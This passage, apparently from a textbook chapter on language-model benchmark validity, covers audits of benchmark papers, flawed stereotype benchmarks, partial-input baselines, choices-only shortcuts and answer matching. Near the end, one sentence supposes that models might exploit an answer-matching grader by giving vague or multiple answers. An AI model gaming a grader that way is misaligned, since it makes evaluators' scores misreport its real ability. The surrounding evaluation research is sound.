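| Takes at least some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% of benchmarks | 0.56 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks | Not reported |
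| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks | 0.31 |
| Compares results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% of benchmarks | 0.22 |
| Gives a human baseline | 32.4% of benchmarks | 0.61 |

A definition is contested if people use the term in several ways or nobody has defined it clearly. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. The 47.8% covers only papers that offer a definition, so it is about 37% of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.478). But the paper's appendix counts 225 contested capabilities and 203 widely agreed ones, which would put the contested share at about 53%, so these figures support nothing more precise than "about half". A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, because a team can choose one meaning of "harmlessness", state it and measure it well, as long as readers don't assume another.

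Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are easy to get, was the only sampling method in 12.3% of benchmarks and was combined with others in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them wouldn't predict how well a model performs on calculations with large numbers.

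Many benchmarks also reuse items from other tests. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6% took items from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources, with some overlap between the two groups. Another benchmark was the only source for 7.7%. HELM's use of BoolQ shows that items that suit one purpose may not suit another, so a paper that reuses items needs to argue that they suit its own purpose.

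The most striking figure in the table is the 16.0% for statistics. Without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether one model is better than another or scored higher by chance. Suppose two models score 85% and 83% on 500 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500), or about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. (Comparing the models item by item would usually give a smaller error, but that is also a statistical method.) The 16.0% includes papers that reported only an estimate of uncertainty, so the share that ran a significance test may be lower.

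Bean and colleagues counted evidence of construct validity generously. The 53.4% includes papers that used real programming problems and papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The review also reports that 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting, but according to its appendix, only 23 benchmarks, about 5%, did so. The reviewers considered the other 119 realistic already. For a medical benchmark built from exam questions, such a comparison would test whether the highest-scoring models also give doctors the most useful help. Few papers included this kind of check, although it's the most direct evidence for anyone who wants to use a model outside the test.

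Benchmark papers did much better at keeping their claims within their own definitions. Reviewers judged that the claims in the results matched the scope of the paper's definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. But this is a weak requirement, because a paper that defines a capability broadly can make broad claims and still meet it. In 196 cases, reviewers recorded that the benchmark claimed to measure everything its definition covered.

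People have already begun to misreport the review's figures. Its recommendations section describes the 47.8% as a share of benchmarks, and *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites it in that form. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, gives 27% for convenience sampling and leaves out the benchmarks that used no other method. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in a popular article, *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they were measuring. That is consistent with the review's 78.2% only if many of the definitions were unclear.

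### How far to trust the counts

The kappa for whether a paper defines its capability is only 0.07. Two reviewers of the same paper gave the same answer 54% of the time. If each had ignored the paper and said "yes" at random 78% of the time, they would have agreed about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). So few papers were reviewed twice that this gap could be chance, but the reviewers clearly had different ideas of what counts as an explicit definition. One may have accepted "we test reasoning, the ability to draw conclusions from premises", while another may have wanted a definition precise enough to settle which items belong in the test. The 78.2% is therefore a poor guide to how many papers have a usable definition.

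Kappa was also low for how papers sampled their items and how realistic their tasks were. It was much higher, at 0.61, for whether a paper gives a human baseline, which is easier to look up. So the review is more reliable about what papers contain than about questions that required interpretation, including many of those closest to construct validity.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conferences leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review and those in specialist journals. The review does include 33 papers from industry alone and 186 from mixed teams, but a laboratory's private tests may be better or worse than published ones, and we can't tell which from the review. It also covers few older benchmarks, because only 14 of the 2,189 papers that passed the keyword search were from 2018 and 2019. BoolQ, for example, appeared in 2019 at a conference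 that the review covers only from 2020.

Bean and colleagues conclude that nearly every paper has a weakness in at least one area. Many of these weaknesses are statistical, with 84% of papers falling short in that area. A paper can lack error bars and still have an excellent set of items, so the overall conclusion is less damning than it sounds. The figures for each area are more useful because they show which kinds of evidence are scarce.

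### Reading the items

An audit of papers can show that an argument is missing, but not whether the test items measure what they should. Blodgett and colleagues examined the items of four benchmarks that are supposed to measure stereotyping in language systems. Stereotyping is a tendency that designers want models to avoid rather than an ability, but researchers infer both from responses to test items.

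Two of the benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, contain pairs of sentences or phrases. In each pair, one is meant to express a stereotype. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, and the ideal is 50%. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, test whether a system links pronouns to occupations more accurately when the pronoun fits a gender stereotype.

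Four authors independently read items from all four benchmarks, agreed on a list of possible flaws, and then labelled random samples of 100 items (for Winogender, all 120 sentence templates). They asked whether each benchmark was based on a clear and consistent idea of stereotyping and whether its items fitted that idea, rather than imposing their own definition.

| Benchmark | Items with none of the flaws | Items with no flaws or only basic ones, such as typos |
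|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, requiring world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to test for racial stereotypes. The item begins "I really like Norweigan salmon", with the misspelling in the original. The model must then choose between an exchange student who starred in art shows and drama performances and one who starred in the football team. It's unclear what either student has to do with salmon, or which racial stereotype a preference for one would reveal.

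Other items look more sensible but give misleading results because their scores partly reflect something other than stereotyping, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence using "rich" instead of "poor". A model may assign the first version a higher probability because it fits the meaning of "poor", but the benchmark counts this towards stereotyping. A StereoSet item about Afghanistan uses the true statement that most people there are Muslim. A factually accurate model should assign this a higher probability than a false alternative, so accuracy can be mistaken for prejudice.

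Some designs can't detect the stereotype they are meant to test. StereoSet keeps the group fixed and changes its description, as in "The mother was caring" and "The mother was mean". Blodgett and colleagues argue that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, so the benchmark would have to compare mothers with fathers to test for it. Construct underrepresentation is another problem. Blodgett and colleagues found little analysis of which stereotypes the benchmarks cover, including stereotypes about people who belong to more than one group, such as Black women.

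These percentages depend on Blodgett and colleagues' list of flaws, and another team might be more lenient. In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia, Vania and colleagues had asked online workers to validate samples of items, and the workers approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. Nangia and colleagues took this as evidence that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable. Blodgett and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, and very few sound items in either. The two checks applied different standards, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the workers were careless. Still, the problem with the item about Vince is easy to see once pointed out, which is a good reason to give the stricter check more weight. The flaws are also specific enough to act on, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes using Blodgett and colleagues' guidelines to clean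 up items from both benchmarks.

### Missing arguments and invalid tests

A test can be valid even if the paper presenting it doesn't justify it. COPA, for example, might measure causal reasoning well even though the SuperGLUE paper never explains why. Liu and colleagues relied only on the three papers, not on websites or code, so they may have missed explanations elsewhere. They can show that the papers give readers little reason to accept the capability claims, but not that the items fail to measure those capabilities.

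A benchmark can contain bad items even if its paper defines the capability, cites theory and reports a validation study. CrowS-Pairs, for example, would do fairly well on a checklist that asked whether its designers had validated the data. Bean and colleagues' figure of 53.4% is the share of papers that offer evidence, whether or not that evidence is good.

Audits of papers are still worth doing because they help us find where problems are likely. If HELM's designers had needed to explain why BoolQ questions bring out social bias, they would probably have noticed the difficulty. Reading the test items is slower and requires people who know the subject, but it can show that a particular score is misleading.

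### Audits from 2026

More recent audits look at related problems, but none repeats Bean and colleagues' review on newer benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) studied 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models with full text available, only 21.2% say whether the models' reasoning mode was on. So even if a benchmark is valid and its designers make modest claims, its users often generalise from one model in one configuration to AI as a whole.

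*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model judges the output of other systems, and found that about 46% of the eligible papers reported statistical uncertainty. This is far above Bean and colleagues' 16.0%, but it doesn't show that reporting has improved, because these papers compare systems and need not introduce a benchmark. A language model coded the papers, and its coding matched human checks about 88% of the time.

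*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they report how they ran their evaluations. Four papers on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. Eight on agent benchmarks, which test whether models can carry out multi-step tasks, averaged 0.38, and none of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. Twelve papers are too few to establish a trend. Still, readers who don't know how a model was set up can't tell whether the model or the setup caused a failure, though full reporting doesn't make a test valid.

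Other researchers are trying to audit benchmarks without relying on the papers' descriptions of them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compare how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks and find that tests of supposedly different capabilities often rank models similarly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a program that applies one set of criteria to many kinds of benchmark, which could make it much easier to check individual items.

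However, automated audits can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) made small changes to the items of five safety benchmarks to test whether two models' scores changed only when they should. One change was supposed to relabel the answer options, but on two of the benchmarks the scoring code ignored it. The models received the same text as before, so their scores couldn't change, and the audit would have reported this as stability. The program that extracted answers also could read only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. Li and colleagues caught these errors by inspecting the models' inputs and outputs, which a reader with only the final scores couldn't have done.

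## Items that can be answered from part of the input

Blodgett and colleagues read test items one at a time, which can reveal a confusing question. But even a careful reader can miss an annotation artifact this way, because the pattern shows only across thousands of items. Researchers look for such patterns with partial-input baselines, which are models that receive only part of each item.

### The partial-input test

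Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps:

1. Choose which part of the item to keep. Researchers usually remove a part that the named capability has to act on. For NLI this is the premise, because judging whether one sentence follows from another takes both.
2. Cut every training item and test item down to the part that remains.
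3. Train a new model on the shortened training items.
4. Score it on the shortened test items.

Researchers then compare the score with chance, which is 25% if there are four options and each is correct equally often. If some answers are more common than others, they use a majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. A score well above this level means the remaining part of the item contains clues to the answer. With a large language model, researchers can also skip the training and put the shortened items in a prompt.

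The test checks the first step in Schlangen's reconstruction, that a system needs the capability to do the task. A model that never sees the premise can't compare it with the hypothesis. If that model scores 67%, the same score from another model is no evidence that the other model compares them.

### How NLI hypotheses gave away their labels

The best-known results come from SNLI. Its workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that workers settled on a few quick ways of writing these hypotheses.

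One premise is a caption describing a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The entailed hypothesis restates the caption more vaguely, saying that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The worker used "not" to write the contradiction, which says that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

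These habits, repeated across half a million hypotheses, left annotation artifacts. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and added details such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" became signs of a neutral hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a word indicates a label by the share of the word's occurrences that have that label. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, because a worker can contradict almost any activity by saying that the person is sleeping. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attributed to the many photos of dogs.

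Some of the artifacts may come from the workers' instructions, which included sample hypotheses about animals outdoors and about puppies running to catch a stick. In the hypotheses the workers wrote, "animals" and "outdoors" were signs of entailment, and purpose clauses were signs of neutral hypotheses.

The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

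Gururangan and colleagues tested how well these clues together predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, but it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for the majority baseline. On MultiNLI (MNLI), whose premises come from many kinds of writing and speech, it scored about 53%, against 35%. Poliak and colleagues got similar results with a neural network, which scored 69% on SNLI and 55% on MNLI.

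Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people were asked to write hypotheses. The model did not beat the baseline on SICK, where researchers generated the sentence pairs by rule and people only labelled them.

A hypothesis-only model can also score well because general knowledge is enough to label some hypotheses. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both the premise and the hypothesis. Many of the dataset's hypotheses were statements like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge is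 part of understanding language, but object that it isn't inference from one sentence to another, which NLI datasets are meant to test.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They tested three leading NLI models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but the hard items may also be hard for other reasons, such as doubtful labels. And since the hypothesis-only classifier got every hard item wrong, a model that got 72.7% of them right must have used information that the classifier didn't.

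Deleting the easy items would not necessarily fix the dataset. If designers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would be entailed or neutral, and a model could learn that pattern instead. The fault is in how words are distributed across labels, so each item can be sound on its own. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the patterns across labels, or warning workers when they overuse a pattern as they write.

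### Reading tests with parts missing

A reading-comprehension item has a passage and a question, and researchers can test a model with only one of them. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* by pairing questions with the wrong passages, or passages with the wrong questions. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the real passage and 52.5% with it. On four of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of very simple stories generated from templates, a model scored over 80% without the real question.

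SQuAD did much better on this test. Its main metric, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The model Kaushik and Lipton tested scored 79.1 with both the real question and the real passage, 14.8 without the real question and 4.0 without the real passage. They called SQuAD unusually well designed. However, SQuAD's answers are phrases copied from the passage, so a model without the real passage was almost bound to fail. The low score therefore doesn't show that a model needs to understand the passage to answer the questions.

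Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, listed 12 skills that reading might require and, for each one, altered the text so that a model couldn't use that skill. For example, they shuffled the words to test whether items require understanding word order. If a model answers an item correctly both before and after the change, the item can be solved without that skill.

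They applied this to BERT on ten datasets. The table gives the average share of BERT's original score that remained after some of the changes.

| Change to the text | Skill it removes | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete causal words such as "because" | Reasoning about stated causes | 99.6% |
| Delete logical words such as "not" and "every" | Explicit logical reasoning | 98.7% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | Understanding how sentences relate | 95.4% |
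| Delete function words such as "the" and "of" | Recognising function words | 89.2% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | Working out a sentence's meaning from its structure | 78.5% |
| Shuffle all the words in the passage | Recognising word order | 61.6% |
| Replace each word with a code for its part of speech and a number | Recognising vocabulary | 47.4% |

The last change, which replaced words with codes, affected SQuAD less than most datasets. One SQuAD question is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858", and the passage says that she reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The saint's name became "noun27 noun28 noun29", and BERT, which had trained on text in this code, still picked it out. It could do so by finding where codes from the question reappear in the passage. Across the first version of SQuAD, BERT scored an F1 of 61.2 on coded text, compared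 with 91.5 on ordinary text, which suggests that much of its success required no knowledge of what any word means.

The figures for logical and causal words are harder to interpret. Deleting "not" matters only for questions whose answers depend on it, and if there are few of these, an average over whole datasets can obscure the effect. The small drops may therefore reflect construct underrepresentation, meaning that the datasets contain too few questions about logic for BERT's failures on them to show.

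Sugawara and colleagues also checked whether people could answer the damaged items. They took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled all the words in each passage. People could find a reasonable basis for an answer in 30% of the questions, while BERT still got 75% right. One passage was about a teacher who greets each pupil with praise and a high-five. The scrambled version is nonsense, but BERT chose "He praises his students one by one". BERT may have been using patterns in the answer options that people don't notice.

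The method can show that an item doesn't need a skill, but not that it does. A model that fails after the change may be struggling with text unlike anything it trained on. When Sugawara and colleagues also trained BERT on passages with shuffled sentences, it kept 91.8% of its score, up from 78.5%. A question also doesn't have to test every skill. One that requires readers to combine two distant facts can be good even if the wording of each sentence hardly matters.

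Kaushik and Lipton want every paper that introduces a reading comprehension dataset to report how well models score when given only the question or only the passage. They suspect that peer review discourages this, because reviewers may be more likely to accept a dataset paper that leaves out unflattering results.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many current benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so researchers can remove the question and show a model only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four language models this way on three benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. They gave the models between 5 and 25 solved examples in the prompt, without training them on the task. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the models did significantly better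 than the majority baseline, by up to 33 percentage points.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether models could answer from part of the input because they had memorised the answers. They gave the models the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or printing the correct answer four times. Other than by guessing, a model could then name the right letter only if it remembered it. The models hardly ever beat the majority baseline, so they probably had not memorised the items in that form.

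Some options may also look right on their own, whatever the question. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all four, so they were probably also comparing the options. They could sometimes work out the missing question too. Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2, one of the four models, to guess the question for ARC items and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases, it guessed a question that one of the options did answer and then chose the right answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

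Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers more evidence of how they reach an answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, all of which beat chance when given only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. In one item, the question was which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

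In other cases, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question, according to their written reasoning. A pupil who did this would be using some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. But a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers ran several checks for this and found no sign that the reasoning concealed the models' methods, but they still treat it as "soft evidence".

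*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that separates harmful shortcuts from harmless ones. The program has three models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models get the answer right and the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but the program flagged only 6%. Dropping the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

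The drop from 83% to 6% may make TruthfulQA look better than it is. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model that seems to guess a question may have memorized it. Guessing it would still take some skill at predicting what test writers ask, which isn't part of being truthful.

### Trained and prompted models

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no separate training items, they trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

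Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, from 23% with prompting alone to 41%. A prompted model can exploit only the clues it can recognize from what it already knows, but a trained model can also learn from examples how correct and incorrect options differ, including quirks of a single benchmark that no model would guess in advance. The 41% is therefore the better measure of how many clues MMLU-Pro contains, while the 23% is closer to what a model could gain from them in ordinary use, as long as it hasn't trained on the benchmark.

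Chandak and colleagues found clues to the answers even in recent, difficult tests. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions in 285 fields, the trained model scored 34%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images, it scored 51% without seeing the question or the image.

Language models wrote many of the wrong options, which may be part of the problem. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but the trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU (39%). At least one item also has two correct options. It asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer key accepts "zero" but counts "does not change" as wrong.

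### Correcting for guesses

The 34% on SuperGPQA includes some lucky guesses. Suppose the trained model can identify the right answer to a share *s* of the items from clues, and guesses blindly on the rest. If chance is *c*, its accuracy will be

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

We can rearrange this to get the usual correction for guessing:

*s* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For SuperGPQA, this is (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 27%. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

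| Benchmark | Chance | Trained model, options only | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA (version 2) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The correction makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of answer options. The second version of TruthfulQA has only two options per question, so its 83% is less extreme than it looks, though still very high.

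The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options with equal probability, but real test-takers often have partial knowledge. If a model could rule out seven of the ten options in every SuperGPQA item and then guessed among the remaining three, it would score about 33% without being able to identify a single answer. The 27% therefore describes how much information the options reveal, expressed as an equivalent share of fully known answers, and isn't a count of broken items.

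### Patterns that the test misses

A low partial-input score is weaker evidence than a high one. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the label itself. A hypothesis-only model gets the same hypothesis with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, but a model given the whole item can answer by copying the premise.

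A premise-only model would detect this, so in the second version they hid the label across both sentences by adding one code letter to the premise and another to the hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. C with D means entailment, C with B means contradiction and C with F means neutral. Each letter appears equally often with all three labels, so neither letter alone helps predict the label, but a model that sees both sentences can get every item right by learning nine pairs of letters.

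Feng and colleagues found that some SNLI items can be answered from the hypothesis and a single word of the premise. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one item, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". With that noun, the model correctly chose "contradiction", probably because people who face a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling. The word "camera" doesn't establish whether this boy is crying, so Feng and colleagues count the pattern as an artifact that the hypothesis-only test misses.

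### Shortcuts that models don't take

A high partial-input score does not show that models with access to the whole item rely on the same clues. The partial-input model is a different model, trained on different data, and it had only the clues to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a model that could also use the premise. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger picked items that simple models could solve, mostly from clues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed.

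In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, since she is walking an ox through a green field. Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise so that the ox carries her across the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that had learned only to associate such hypotheses with contradiction would get the changed item wrong.

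RoBERTa got 90% of these changes from contradiction to entailment right. It got 76% to 78% right on four of the other five kinds of change, but only 42% when the label went from neutral to entailment. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in both sentences got 16% of all the edited SNLI items right, so the edits hadn't introduced easy new clues. With 50 items for each kind of change, the separate percentages are imprecise, but RoBERTa was clearly using the premise most of the time. Its average over the six kinds was about 73%, well below its usual 91%. The clues in the hypotheses and the oddness of premises like the one about an ox in the Sahara may both contribute to that gap.

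Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random, which requires no rewriting and nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer. If a model predicts "contradiction" both before and after the swap, it is probably ignoring the premise. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on shortcuts depended mainly on the data, so Srikanth and Rudinger's reassuring result doesn't apply everywhere. They also found that GPT-3 became less sensitive to these swaps as they added solved examples to the prompt, even though its test accuracy rose.

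In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) collected 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question must get half of the answers wrong. Balepur and Rudinger found the pairs by searching six commonsense benchmarks for questions whose correct answers appeared among each other's wrong options.

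They then ranked 12 models on the original benchmarks and on the pairs. The rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranking 12 models involves 66 comparisons between two models, and a tau of 0.88 means that only about four of them came out differently. No model ranked high mainly because of shortcuts. But the ranking also wouldn't have changed if shortcuts had raised every model's score by the same amount, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the scores are too high.

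A partial-input score is best read as a fact about the dataset. A high score shows that a model can do well without the capability being tested, and it is a better baseline than chance. On SNLI, for instance, only the part of a score above about 70% is evidence of inference from premise to hypothesis. A partial-input score can't show how a particular model answers when it has the whole item. To learn that, researchers have to change the part they suspect the model ignores and see whether its answers change.

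### Asking for an answer instead of a choice

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options and any clues in them. The tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than grading without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true.

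They first tried this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems where a program can check free-form answers by rule. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A very small matching model reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 when it graded with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options. Multiple choice was bound to do worse because this comparison takes free-form answers as the standard, but the gap is still large.

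On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The change of format also lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by over 20% and moved several models up or down the rankings.

Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost about the same as with multiple choice, or less, because models write longer responses when given options. Preparing the questions is harder. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?") or have several correct answers. After Chandak and colleagues removed these, less than half of the items were left, and a larger share of them were about science and mathematics. A benchmark that covered many subjects may therefore cover fewer after conversion to answer matching, unless its designers rewrite the questions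 or list every acceptable answer.

Models might also learn to exploit the matcher, perhaps by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching. Answer matching is also a poor fit for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where good answers can differ too much for one reference to cover them. It doesn't address contamination either, because a model that has memorised an answer can produce it without seeing any options.

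## Items built to isolate a linguistic phenomenon

A model can use every component of a test item and still ignore a word such as "not". To support a claim that a model "handles negation" or "knows subject–verb agreement", researchers need items whose answers depend on that feature of language, which linguists call a phenomenon. They have tried tagging items with the phenomena they contain, choosing items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, pairing grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and making small edits to existing items that change the answer.

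### Tagged examples

In 1996 Robin Cooper and colleagues published FraCaS, a set of 346 problems for testing whether computer systems can draw conclusions from sentences. A problem has one to five statements and a question to answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know". Each problem belongs to a category such as quantifiers ("all", "most"), ellipsis (words left out because the reader can supply them) or anaphora (words like "her" that refer back to something).

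A survey of diagnostic benchmarks by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) includes an anaphora problem with the statement "Mary used her workstation" and the question "Is Mary female?" The answer, "yes", is supposed to follow from the statement alone, but a system that ignored "her" and only knew that Mary is usually a woman's name would also get it right. Some categories are also very small. FraCaS has 80 problems on quantifiers but only 8 on verbs, so a single mistake on a verb problem lowers the verb score by 12.5 percentage points.

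Wang and colleagues loosely followed FraCaS when they wrote a diagnostic set to accompany GLUE's nine main tasks. They made sentence pairs by slightly editing text from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers. They labelled each pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise, which gave about 1,100 NLI examples. They also tagged the examples with the phenomena involved, which fall into four groups: word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic, and world knowledge.

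In one pair, the first sentence says that the timing of a meeting "has not been set", and the second that it "has not been considered". People have to consider a time before they set it, so the second sentence entails the first, but not the reverse. The pair has two tags, one for the relation between "set" and "considered" and one for the way negation reverses the direction of an entailment. A model that gets the pair wrong may have trouble with either, and the score doesn't show which. Multiple tags are common in the set, and by AL Jallad and colleagues' count, the average pair belongs to about 1.3 of the four groups.

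Wang and colleagues scored models by the correlation between predicted and correct labels, scaled so that perfect agreement scores 100 and guessing scores about 0. Their best model scored 28 overall, against 80 for six NLP researchers on a sample. The same model scored 85 on universal quantifiers such as "all" and 42 on double negation. They warn that scores "should be compared between models but not between categories", so this gap doesn't show that the model understood "all" better than double negatives. The categories contain different sentences, and some are easier for reasons unrelated to the tag. In the quantifier examples, they found that the presence of a word like "all" was often enough to predict the label.

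A benchmark's claim to cover negation or logic also depends on whose list of phenomena it uses. AL Jallad and colleagues found no standard list and no agreed names. GLUE groups negation, conditionals and many other phenomena under logic, a category FraCaS lacks. Ellipsis is a main category in FraCaS but a subdivision of sentence structure in GLUE. CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, has nine categories with no subdivisions. "Logic" scores from different benchmarks may therefore measure largely different abilities, and checking a benchmark for construct underrepresentation (missing parts of the capability) requires choosing a list first. AL Jallad and colleagues suggest that linguists oversee a shared hierarchy.

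Even with a shared list, designers would need labelling conventions. "John gave Gary a dollar" contradicts "Gary gave John a dollar" if both sentences describe the same event, but both could be true if the two men exchanged dollars. GLUE's designers adopted a rule for such cases and acknowledged that some readers would disagree with the resulting labels.

### Items on which a shortcut fails

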